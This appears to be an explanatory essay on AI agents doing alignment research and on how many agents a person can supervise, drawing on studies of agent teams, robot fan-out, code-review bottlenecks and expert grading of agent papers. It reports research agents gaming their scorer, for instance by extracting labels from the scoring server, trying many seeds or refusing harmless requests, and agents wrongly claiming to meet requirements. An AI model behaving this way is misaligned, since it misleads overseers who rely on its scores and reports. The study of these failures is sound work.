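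A search program can force agents to explore by favouring neglected approaches, but it may rate an approach by its score alone. In an example from Wen and colleagues, an idea fails because of a badly chosen training setting. The program might abandon the approach, whereas an agent could read the training logs, correct the setting and try again. They did not validate any of these development findings at full scale, but the findings are consistent with one another. It seems to help to tell an agent roughly where to look and let it decide what to do there.

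### What people still did

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing the answer to only one question and checking whether the PGR rose. Limiting submissions suppressed such tricks only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten across hundreds of hours of work.

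None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and after they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that used them, and concluded that people must inspect both the results and the methods.

A trial on a production model was also disappointing, as one of the agents' methods improved Claude Sonnet 4 by only half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic described it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached a PGR of only 0.78 in the laboratory. They tried only one simple way of obtaining the model's preferences and suspect that this explains the poor result. The trial is therefore little evidence about the method that reached 0.97, and nobody has yet shown that the agents' work helps a production model.

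People did part of all four coordination tasks in this experiment:

| Task | What people did | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Directing | Chose the problem and models, and set the starting directions | Proposed hypotheses and planned experiments |
| Deduplicating | Made the starting directions different and built the forum | Posted findings and read those of others |
| Integrating | Built the code store | Reused each other's code |
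| Checking | Built the datasets and scorer, looked for cheating and tested ideas on other data | Tested which parts of a method mattered |

The $18,000 doesn't include this human work. Wen and colleagues say understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than proposing them would have. They also chose a problem with a single numerical measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

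### Human ideas as starting points

In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether experienced researchers could give agents a better start. The agents worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

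Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Four other agents first surveyed the published research. Then each of the five repeatedly chose a method, described it in a short paper, trained the target model for about 30 minutes and submitted it to an evaluator. The result and code went to a shared forum, and a leaderboard ranked all the methods, so that the agents could build on each other's work instead of duplicating it.

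The evaluator measured how much each method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. It took the geometric mean of these results across three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it left any benchmark unimproved. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For comparison, 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of them, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's abilities. However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison between people and agents.

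In the more informative experiment, the agents in 30 runs began by faithfully implementing a human researcher's idea, and could then modify it or abandon it for something better. In 30 other runs, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether a variety of human ideas would help. They compared three kinds of team working on jailbreaks: teams with no human idea, teams whose five agents shared one idea, and teams whose agents each had a different idea. They ran each kind seven times. The teams with five different ideas started with more variety than the teams sharing one (1.9 bits of entropy compared with 1.5), but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, the entropy there would be if 92% of recent methods belonged to one family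 and the rest to another. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the difference was within the margin of error.

This seems to contradict the April result, which may be because the experiments differed. The August researchers supplied complete methods, while the April researchers supplied vague directions, and Wen and colleagues had already found that specific ideas chosen in advance worked badly. The August agents also started with a survey of a well-studied field, which gave even the teams without human ideas a range of approaches to consider. The August experiment on variety was also less likely to be skewed by chance, because it had seven runs of each kind, while April's had a single pair of teams.

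### When similar work is useful

Agents can use the same family of methods without repeating each other's work. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods built on a published technique by training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, but they varied in how they obtained those answers and what they added. Five agents refining one good method may be dividing the work sensibly, yet an entropy score based on families of methods would be the same if all five ran the same experiment.

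Across the ten failures, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how broadly the agents explored and how well they did. Variety declined only slightly while scores kept rising. But scores reached about 80% of their final level in the first quarter of a run, when most teams were still trying a wider range of methods. Early variety and later refinement may both be useful.

*FML-bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that do machine-learning research, found that among agents using the same language model, those that explored more widely tended to perform better. Those agents also differed in how they searched, so wider exploration may not have been the cause.

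Chen and colleagues had an AI judge block any agent's proposal that it rated as not surprising enough, which made the winning methods much more novel. On the benchmarks, this improved the result for sycophancy and made no difference for power seeking. In separate simulated conversations, the novel method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Requiring novelty can move agents away from their usual ideas, but it does not guarantee that the new ideas are better.

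### The direction built into the benchmarks

The August study weakens the case for having experienced researchers suggest methods, at least when agents can test about 150 of their own. It does much less to weaken the case for human direction as a whole, because people had already made many of the important decisions. They selected the ten failures and the benchmarks, and set the rules about which training data the agents could use. Each agent's briefing, even on the teams without a human idea, defined the behaviour to correct and gave a one-line hint about how to improve each benchmark.

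The researchers vetted every candidate benchmark by hand, inspecting roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses to check that the labels were correct and that the benchmark elicited the intended behaviour. Each of the ten failures had four to six benchmarks, so they inspected perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 items, not counting those from rejected candidates. The amount of work would be the same whether five or fifty agents worked on these problems.

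The choice of benchmarks largely determined whether the agents' work was useful. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model is processing), the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team had never seen, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). Three teams working on jailbreaks, each scored on a different benchmark, also improved on their own benchmarks but not on the others.

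People also had to anticipate ways the agents could score well with undesirable results. In a week-long run on a larger model, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.0, but the evaluator rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. The best acceptable submission reached 21.6. The researchers had added the check for excessive refusals beforehand, knowing that refusing more is the easiest way for a model to look safe. Without it, the agents' best score would have been more than twice as high, but for a less helpful model.

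Chen and colleagues also note that the comparison does not test whether human ideas help in general, because every team read the same published research. They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods. People would then direct research mainly by deciding what counts as success.

### Forums and assigned experiments

Once people have defined success, agents can do more to avoid repeating each other's work. Laboratories have been trying shared records for some time. *AgentRxiv* (2025) introduced a server where groups of agents could publish papers and search those of other groups. How useful it is depends on whether agents find the relevant work. Wen and colleagues compared three ways of sharing findings and got the best results by copying every finding into each agent's sandbox. Keyword searches returned only what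 an agent already knew to look for, but an agent with local copies could browse and find something unexpected.

It is hard to say how much a forum helps. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum and leaderboard from a team working on sycophancy, the share of the gap the team closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. But each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs of the same arrangement differed by more than those 6.2 percentage points. A team that had no internet access but kept its literature survey closed 29.4%, more than the 23.3% for the team that had everything, which also suggests that chance played a large part.

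Posting a plan doesn't guarantee that other agents will respect it. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined a run of CORAL, an existing system whose agents choose their own experiments and share what they learn. Two agents translating a software library added the same feature to the same version and received the same score. They then overlapped again on the next feature, although one had posted a note claiming it. The agents in *CooperBench* similarly ignored each other's messages.

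Zhang and colleagues therefore had a separate agent, the Advisor, choose the experiments. In each round, a program summarises what all the agents have tried, grouped by approach, and separates failures caused by bugs from ideas that ran properly but did not help. The Advisor reads the summary and assigns each worker a specific experiment. The workers don't see each other's work, and the Advisor starts every round with no memory of its earlier reasoning, so it can reconsider its plan as results arrive.

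In experiments that resumed from the same saved point, removing the Advisor's assignments reduced average progress every time, and workers repeatedly built the same feature. The Advisor used less than 0.6% of the tokens because the workers ran long experiments between assignments. This overhead was much smaller than that of Kim and colleagues' centralized teams.

Wen and colleagues found that specific ideas prepared in advance did badly. The Advisor probably avoided this problem because it chooses experiments after seeing the latest results and lets the workers decide how to carry them out. However, all of the tasks had automatic scores, so the Advisor could easily tell which approaches were working.

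Gao and colleagues' system has no central planner. Its agents propose experiments on a forum, criticise each other's proposals before using any compute, and keep a list of dead ends. They form teams around different approaches and reorganize when progress stops. When asked to improve the training of a small language model, they reached a target in 34 experiments, while a single-agent system took 65. It is unclear how much of the reduction came from avoiding repetition, since the criticism may also have removed bad ideas. On the study's biomedical tasks, the researchers tried to steer the agents apart by listing general approaches in their prompts.

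Recommendations are a looser way to steer agents. In *Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), 13 agents worked for nearly 12 days on setting a language model's weights without training it, using material from other models. Nobody assigned the tasks. The agents recorded 1,703 contributions in a shared history, and the system suggested experiments on neglected branches as well as the leading ones. The agents closed 62% of the gap to a trained model. This single run shows that agents can sustain a long project without a planner, but it doesn't show how many repeated experiments the suggestions prevented.

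All these methods steer agents by the results the system records, which is risky when the score is a poor guide. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes research agents settling on a narrow range of changes because those changes reliably raise the score, even when the underlying system has not improved. An Advisor could give fifty agents fifty different experiments and still direct them all towards a misleading score. Somebody would have to notice that the score was wrong before redirecting the agents.

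## How many agents can one person direct at once?

A person can notice a misleading score only by looking at what the agents are doing, and nobody can look closely at fifty agents at once. Robotics researchers met the same difficulty two decades ago, when they wanted one operator to control several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at the same time. They estimated it as

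fan-out = (time alone + attention) / attention

Time alone is how long a robot keeps making acceptable progress while its operator ignores it. Attention is how long the operator must spend on the robot before it can carry on.

### Longer runs and the time spent switching

Suppose an AI agent works alone for 55 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of a researcher's time to read the result and write the next assignment. The fan-out is 60 / 5, or 12 agents. The researcher attends to each in turn and gets back to the first just as it finishes again.

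This assumes that the researcher can switch between agents without delay. If it takes 3 minutes to remember what an agent was doing and why, each visit takes 8 minutes and the fan-out drops to 63 / 8, or about 8 agents, four fewer than before.

If an agent can work alone for 8 hours and its work then takes an hour to review, the fan-out is (8 + 1) / 1, or 9 agents. The run is almost nine times as long as the 55-minute one but needs twelve times as much attention. Longer runs raise fan-out only if attention grows more slowly than the length of the run. They also reduce the share of time lost to switching. Adding 3 minutes of switching to the hour of review lowers the fan-out only to 8.6, which is slightly higher than the figure for the short runs with switching included. After eight hours on other work, though, the researcher may need more than 3 minutes to remember the assignment.

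Olsen and Goodrich gave an example of the demand on an operator's attention growing too fast. A robot that took its orders in formal logic might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take so much effort that the operator would end up worse off. A researcher who spends a morning writing a detailed specification for an agent faces the same trade-off.

Output depends on how much useful work the researcher gets for each minute of attention, so a high fan-out may only mean that the agents are slow. If a faster model does the 55-minute job in 11 minutes, the fan-out falls from 12 to 16 / 5, or 3.2. The researcher still spends 5 minutes on each result and still gets through 12 an hour, with about a quarter of the agents.

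### What happened with robots

In 2004, Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested a version of the formula on simulated robots searching a maze. Eight people raced each other, each with 18 robots and 10 targets to find. All the robots had the same controls, but some were better than others at getting past obstacles. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving at a time.

| Robot | Fan-out, many obstacles | Fan-out, fewer obstacles |
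|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The same people could therefore direct between one or two robots and nine, depending on the robot and the maze. Similarly, a figure for how many AI agents a person can direct would be uninformative without a description of the agents and their tasks.

Olsen and Wood couldn't observe how long people spent thinking about each robot, so they calculated the effort from the other two quantities. If the formula is right, robots with identical controls should take about the same effort, and in these races they did. In another test they changed only the robots' speed. People kept 4.4 of the slowest bouncing robots moving, but only 1.6 of the fastest. The calculated effort per robot was about 40% higher with the slow ones. Olsen and Wood attribute this to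 people having more to monitor and more situations to remember when they direct more robots. If so, a laboratory that measures the attention one agent needs when no others are running will overestimate how many a person can handle.

Measurements made in advance also overestimated how long operators would leave a robot alone. Operators stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and they set short goals because they didn't trust the robots to solve small problems. People probably treat AI agents the same way, so the longest task an agent can complete without help is a poor guide to how long its supervisor will leave it alone.

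Some of the limits came from the task, not from attention. When all the robots started in one corner, they got in each other's way and fan-out was low. Research agents may be limited in a similar way when they all work on one family of methods, since a person who can direct ten agents gains little if the project has only three separate ideas to test.

In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) propose a new version of the model and report that it is more accurate than the usual ones based on time alone. The simple formula is still useful for working out what a claim about numbers of agents implies.

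### What takes up the attention

Olsen and Goodrich divided the operator's attention into choosing which robot to help, recovering the context, planning what the robot should do, and expressing the plan as commands. They thought recovering the context was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. Software can choose which robot needs help, but the operator still has to understand that robot's situation, which may take longer if the choice comes without an explanation. The software can also choose badly. A robot with a broken wheel makes no progress, so software that looks for lack of progress will keep sending the operator back to it, even though the best response might be to abandon it.

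*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of this work with AI agents. It draws on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers, 12 of them at the authors' own large technology company. The developers wrote standing instructions and restrictions before starting an agent, planned the task with it, occasionally watched it work, and reviewed what it produced.

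Much of the attention therefore comes before the agent starts. If the researcher in the earlier example spends 5 minutes planning each task and 5 minutes reviewing it, the fan-out drops from 12 to 6.5. The developers accepted this because planning saved them work later. They divided large jobs into small pieces that touched few files and that they could test separately. In effect, they chose short runs because these are easy to review.

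The developers rarely watched the agents in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that they did not need to, because the tasks were small and the agents finished quickly. When a developer did notice an agent going wrong, correcting it midway often failed. One developer preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. Corrections after the run also took time. The agent might have changed other parts of the code while fixing the fault, so the developers felt they had to review everything again after each correction.

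The developers coped by taking shortcuts:

- They judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming that the agent had followed it.
- They accepted code that passed its tests, although some noted that this depends on how good the tests are.
- They skimmed summaries, file names and explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know well, where they had no means of judging it.

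One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed. There is evidence that models often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is a weaker sign of correctness than it seems.

Shortcuts like these greatly increase fan-out. If the researcher replaces the 5-minute review of each 55-minute run with a 1-minute skim, the formula gives 56 agents instead of 12. That result is meaningful only if a minute is enough to keep the work at an acceptable standard. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary because there is more material than anyone could read, but they do not determine which ones are safe.

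### A tool for supervising several agents

A better display might reduce the attention each agent needs without lowering the standard of the work. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft's research organization who regularly ran several coding agents. Eight usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. They started extra sessions to fill waiting time, then had trouble keeping track of them. Agents sat idle because nobody had noticed their questions. One developer lost more time reconciling overlapping changes than the parallel work had saved.

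Long and colleagues then built a tool that works out which tasks depend on each other and proposes an order, records what each agent has done, and shows on a dashboard which agents have finished or need an answer. Sixteen developers, nearly all fairly new to running agents in parallel, tried it. Each spent 20 minutes on one small app with the tool and 20 minutes on another with GitHub Copilot alone. The researchers varied which setup came first and which app it was used on. Each app came with six tickets, or requested changes.

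| Average per participant | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they expected to supervise comfortably in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed them (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
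| Felt their interventions redirected the agent (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Throughput rose by 63%, and participants ran about one more agent at their peak. The changes in the last two rows were too small to distinguish from chance. The tool helped people see that an agent needed something, but they didn't feel better able to fix the problem. Some said that constantly checking on the agents, as they did without the tool, had kept the details fresh in their minds. One described using the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation."

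The figure of 3.25 agents partly reflects how Long and colleagues designed the tasks. Two of the six tickets changed the same file, two others had to be done in sequence, and the last two were independent. At most four agents could work at once without a conflict or a wait, so the experiment couldn't have shown that anyone can usefully direct ten. The figure of four agents in future is a prediction by people who had just used the tool for the first time.

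Participants also didn't have to review or merge any code. Long and colleagues confirmed that the code contained the reported changes, but they did not measure whether participants could tell good changes from bad ones. The experiment therefore left out much of the attention that the developers in the interview study gave their agents. It also doesn't show which part of the tool helped. A language model planned the order of work, so some of the gain may have come from handing over the planning rather than from the display.

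### Faster checking and missed errors

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether people find the mistakes in an agent's work. They ran three studies of 12 people each, using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows a record of its steps, called a trace.

In the first study, participants ran three jobs at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of the 12 attempts that produced an answer, 10 were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. Adding a pizza to an online order led to only one error in nine attempts.

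Their second study compared three ways of summarising a trace. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though they took longer with the list. Each format came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which is the same shortcut as judging the work by its plan.

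For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new display, with links to the evidence for each item. Participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the ordinary display for four and the new one for the other four. People who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 seconds with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the ordinary one, a difference too small to mean much with 12 participants.

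The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with both the ordinary display and the new one, so the slight gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer correct answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. Green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a tick.

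Under the formula, the new display is an improvement because it reduces attention and so raises fan-out. But a supervisor who used the time saved to take on more agents would approve more wrong answers, and with greater confidence. These participants also had some advantages over a busy supervisor. They knew their job was to judge the answers, they had about five minutes for each, and many of them redid the task themselves in a browser.

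### Claims of 5, 20 and 50 agents

Some practitioners report running more agents than the three or four in these studies. The developer Julien Danjou describes running 5 to 20, and a team at Amazon Web Services claims 50 per engineer. Both figures are self-reported anecdotes. With 50 agents, an engineer who did nothing else for an eight-hour day could give each one an average of just under 10 minutes of attention.

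| Agents per person | Attention available per agent per day |
|---|---|
| 3 (the usual number in the interviews by Long and colleagues) | 160 minutes |
| 5 (Danjou, lower figure) | 96 minutes |
| 20 (Danjou, upper figure) | 24 minutes |
| 50 (AWS team) | 9.6 minutes |

An engineer who splits an eight-hour day among five agents has 96 minutes for each, enough to plan the agent's work and read a good part of it. With 50 agents, the engineer has 9.6 minutes for each, enough to answer a question and look at a summary. Long and colleagues cite a blogger's estimate that a focused person reads 20 to 40 lines of code a minute and an agent writes 140 to 200. At those rates, the engineer could read 200 to 400 lines a day from each of the 50 agents, and an agent writes that much in one to three minutes. Anyone directing 50 busy agents must therefore leave nearly all the checking to tests or other agents,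 or let most of the work go unchecked. If the agents are idle for much of the day, the engineer is directing less work than the number of agents suggests.

The interviews by Long and colleagues include a similar contrast. One developer running five or six agents was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine", which suggests that each agent needed about ten minutes of the developer's time an hour. Another had sent small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud, and may have been supervising less despite having more agents.

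The software engineer Addy Osmani calls the effort of directing agents an "orchestration tax". He argues that the person is the system's single lock, a programming term for a mechanism that lets only one process at a time use a shared resource while the others wait. He advises people to run only as many agents as they can review the work of.

The formula supports this advice. The researcher in the first example spends 5 minutes on each run, with no switching time, and has a fan-out of 12. If the researcher starts 20 agents instead, visiting them all takes 100 minutes. Each agent works for 55 minutes, waits about 40 for its turn and then gets its 5 minutes of attention. The researcher still handles 12 results an hour, so the extra eight agents create a queue without increasing output. The researcher's attention limits output in the same way that the sequential share of a program limits speedup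 in Amdahl's law.

The advice is harder to apply when people can review faster by reviewing less carefully. Danjou, Osmani and the AWS team may all be describing their experience accurately but disagree about what a person must do to direct an agent. This was easy to define in the robot experiments, where a robot counted as active if it was moving. Even there, Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that a robot can approach its target quickly while heading into a dead end. Similarly, an agent that is writing code or running experiments looks equally busy whether or not the work is worth doing.

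### Research that runs for days

The supervisors in these studies mostly handled short tasks. The ParallelPilot trial lasted 20 minutes per app, the participants in the trace studies checked answers to factual questions, and the interviewed developers gave their agents small tasks. Long and colleagues say that short trials may underestimate the effort needed to recover context, because people can still remember what each agent was doing. Dhanorkar and colleagues call for studies of longer and more complex tasks.

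In the case closest to research, which Long and colleagues cite, Kitano and colleagues deployed three research agents for six weeks. They reported "overwhelming information" that users couldn't manage, and responded by sorting the agents' traces into categories. Three agents is well below the fan-out of 8 or 9 in the worked examples.

Estimating fan-out for research would require measurements that these studies don't provide: how long a supervisor takes to judge an unexpected result, how much context is lost over a weekend, and how often a review finds a mistake that matters. The last could change the estimate most. Suppose an agent runs for 8 hours, and its supervisor spends an hour reviewing the work and finds that it misread the question after the first hour. The agent made acceptable progress alone for only 1 hour, so the fan-out for that kind of work is (1 + 1) / 1, or 2 agents, though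 a supervisor who missed the mistake would still calculate (8 + 1) / 1, or 9.

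## Do merging and checking become the human bottleneck?

Agents keep producing results whether or not anyone has time to read them. Unchecked results may be wrong, so in a laboratory with many agents, useful output may depend on how fast people can review the work and merge it into the project.

### When results arrive faster than reviews

Suppose a group's agents finish 50 results a week, and its one reviewer spends an hour on each and can review 40 a week. The backlog grows by 10 results a week. After ten weeks it reaches 100, so a new result waits two and a half weeks for review. Meanwhile, agents may build on results that the reviewer later rejects, and that later work is wasted too.

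The group can stop the backlog from growing without hiring another reviewer if the current one spends 48 minutes on each result instead of an hour, or leaves ten results a week unread. The group would have to discard the unread results, which wastes the compute, or use them unchecked. If it doubled the number of agents, the reviewer would have 24 minutes for each result or, at an hour each, would leave 60 a week unread.

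Waiting times rise steeply even before the reviewer falls behind. If results arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the standard formula for the average time between a result's arrival and the end of its review is

time in weeks = 1 / (reviews possible per week − arrivals per week)

If reviewers can handle 40 reviews a week and 30 arrive, the average wait is a tenth of a week, or four working hours. If 39 arrive, the average wait is a whole week. A 30% increase in output makes the wait ten times as long, so a laboratory could add agents for some time without much delay and then see the delay grow suddenly.

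### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from the company's 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

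By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company's total had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
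| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

For every 100 pull requests the company had at first, it later had 310. The number that received no human review rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The number that people commented on also rose, from 39 to about 65, but by much less than the total number of pull requests.

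Reviewers took on some of the extra load, mostly by approving more changes without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read those changes carefully, but such approvals leave no evidence of it. The load was also uneven, since a few people did so many reviews that they largely determined the averages.

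The company could expand its use of AI much faster than its pool of reviewers. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic has also reported a code-review bottleneck.

Close review became slower as well as rarer. Before the surge, 90% of merged pull requests with written human comments took at most about 63 hours from the first saved change to the merge. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked at about 66 hours and then fell because more of them skipped this kind of review. Late in the period, the company began letting AI tools review and approve some changes automatically. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by having work bypass its human reviewers, who did not get faster.

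It is less clear whether the company lost anything by doing this. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers weren't disproportionately likely to open a bug fix soon after merging a change labelled as AI-written. Perhaps the missing reviews would have found few faults, or the AI reviewers found most of what those reviews would have caught. But somebody has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and He and colleagues point out that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Review also teaches people how the program works, so a company that reviews less may end up with fewer people who can review its code well.

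These results come from one company that encouraged AI use and placed no limit on spending. He and colleagues also can't say exactly how much of the growth AI caused. Their more conservative estimate is that AI made each developer 1.46 times as productive by April 2026, measured in pull requests. The cause matters less for the review queue, because reviewers have to handle every pull request regardless of why it was written.

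### Much more code, slightly more finished software

If review or some other human task limits production, AI should increase code output more than finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found this pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

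| Measure of output | Level after adoption, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further effort, much of it human. The results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the effort needed at the next stage. If that effort stays fixed and the previous stage's output grows by a factor of A, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

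[θ × A⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

where θ is the percentage increase at the next stage that follows from a 1% increase at the previous one. Suppose θ is 0.5. Doubling the amount of code then raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. The limit is like the one in Amdahl's law.

The human effort in the model includes design and coordination as well as review, and Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from the shrinking gains themselves. The elasticity therefore measures how strongly the gains shrink, but it can't identify which human task is responsible or whether something else contributes.

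Part of the gap could come from the units of measurement. A project that publishes a new version every month may put more changes into each one. AI tools may also write longer code or save their work more often, in which case 17 times as many lines would not be 17 times as much work. The study followed developers for about 30 weeks after adoption, so some large projects may not have reached a release by then.

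The figures for commits and releases also describe different groups of people. To calculate a percentage change, Demirer and colleagues had to leave out anyone who had published no releases before adopting the tool. Of the 41,139 adopters of OpenAI's Codex agent in the commit analysis, only 3,033 were in the release analysis. The study relied mainly on public projects and counted only work that reached a project's main version, so it may miss much of what companies build privately.

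Developers may also have lacked good ideas for software that people wanted. New apps became more common in three of the four online stores in the study, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any store. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the apps were poor or users were slow to find them. In either case, faster review would not have helped much.

Review is a plausible part of the explanation, given what happened at He and colleagues' company. But that company doubled its merged pull requests by accepting less human review, so a shortage of reviewers does not always limit output. It can instead reduce how much each piece of work is checked.

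### Why research is harder to check

Reducing review is riskier in research than in software, because software errors are more likely to come to light without it. A faulty program can fail its tests, and if a bad change gets through, users may complain and an engineer can reverse it. A research result often has no test suite, and the code behind it may run perfectly even if the experiment fails to answer the question, uses an unrepresentative dataset or repeats published work. If nobody notices, other agents may base their next experiments on the result, and correcting it later means reconsidering those experiments too.

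Merging also differs between software and research. Tests can often show whether two changes to a program work together, but to combine ten research findings, someone has to judge how relevant each one is and how much it adds to the other nine.

Researchers have partly relied on the quality of a paper's writing to make such judgements quickly. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that this made sense when a polished manuscript took months, but that one author can now produce more plausible papers in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. He recommends that reviewers mostly ignore the writing. This is an opinion piece without measurements, but it identifies a real problem for anyone supervising research agents, because someone skimming fifty well-written reports can no longer assume that the better-written ones are more careful.

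### Two papers that experts rejected

The best reviewer for a piece of research would be someone who had already spent months on the same question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found such reviewers by choosing two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. They gave an agent the main question from each paper, whose answer it could not look up, and asked the paper's authors to grade the result.

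One question was whether changes to a language model's weights could be used to measure and control its personality traits. The other was how to build a detector that warns, before the correct answers are available, that a model trained to make predictions from tables of data is becoming less accurate.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and an additional computing budget. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers. People intervened to work around a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The agents did all the engineering themselves. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments.

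The experts rejected both papers, giving the one on personality traits 2 out of 6 and the one on the detector 1 out of 6. They considered the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents gave up on the more ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on the detector tried several signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. The expert knew from experience that these signals fail, so the experimental result was probably right, but he rejected the paper's general conclusion because it didn't follow from that result.

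AI reviewers had already pointed out most of the faults:

| Fault | Who identified it |
|---|---|
| The detector paper drew a general conclusion from a few failed attempts | Expert and AI reviewer |
| The agent hand-picked the personality traits it studied | Expert and AI reviewer |
| The agent's measure of those traits was questionable | Expert and AI reviewer |
| The paper on traits was dense and full of qualifications | Expert and AI reviewer |
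| The proposed detector amounted to one of two specific published methods | Expert |
| Two parts of the paper described the detector in incompatible ways | Expert |
| The study of traits lacked a comparison with a model trained on general instructions | Expert |

An AI reviewer did say that the detector paper used off-the-shelf methods and largely confirmed what people already believed, but the expert could name the earlier papers and explain how the detector overlapped with each. Kirgis and colleagues quote only parts of the AI reviews in their comparison, so an AI reviewer may have raised the last three points in a passage they didn't quote.

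The experts were also better at judging which faults mattered. The AI reviewers listed the most damaging problems among many minor ones, and usually recommended a "weak reject" for papers that the experts found clearly unacceptable. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, although they needed to redesign the experiments or start again. Each agent finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

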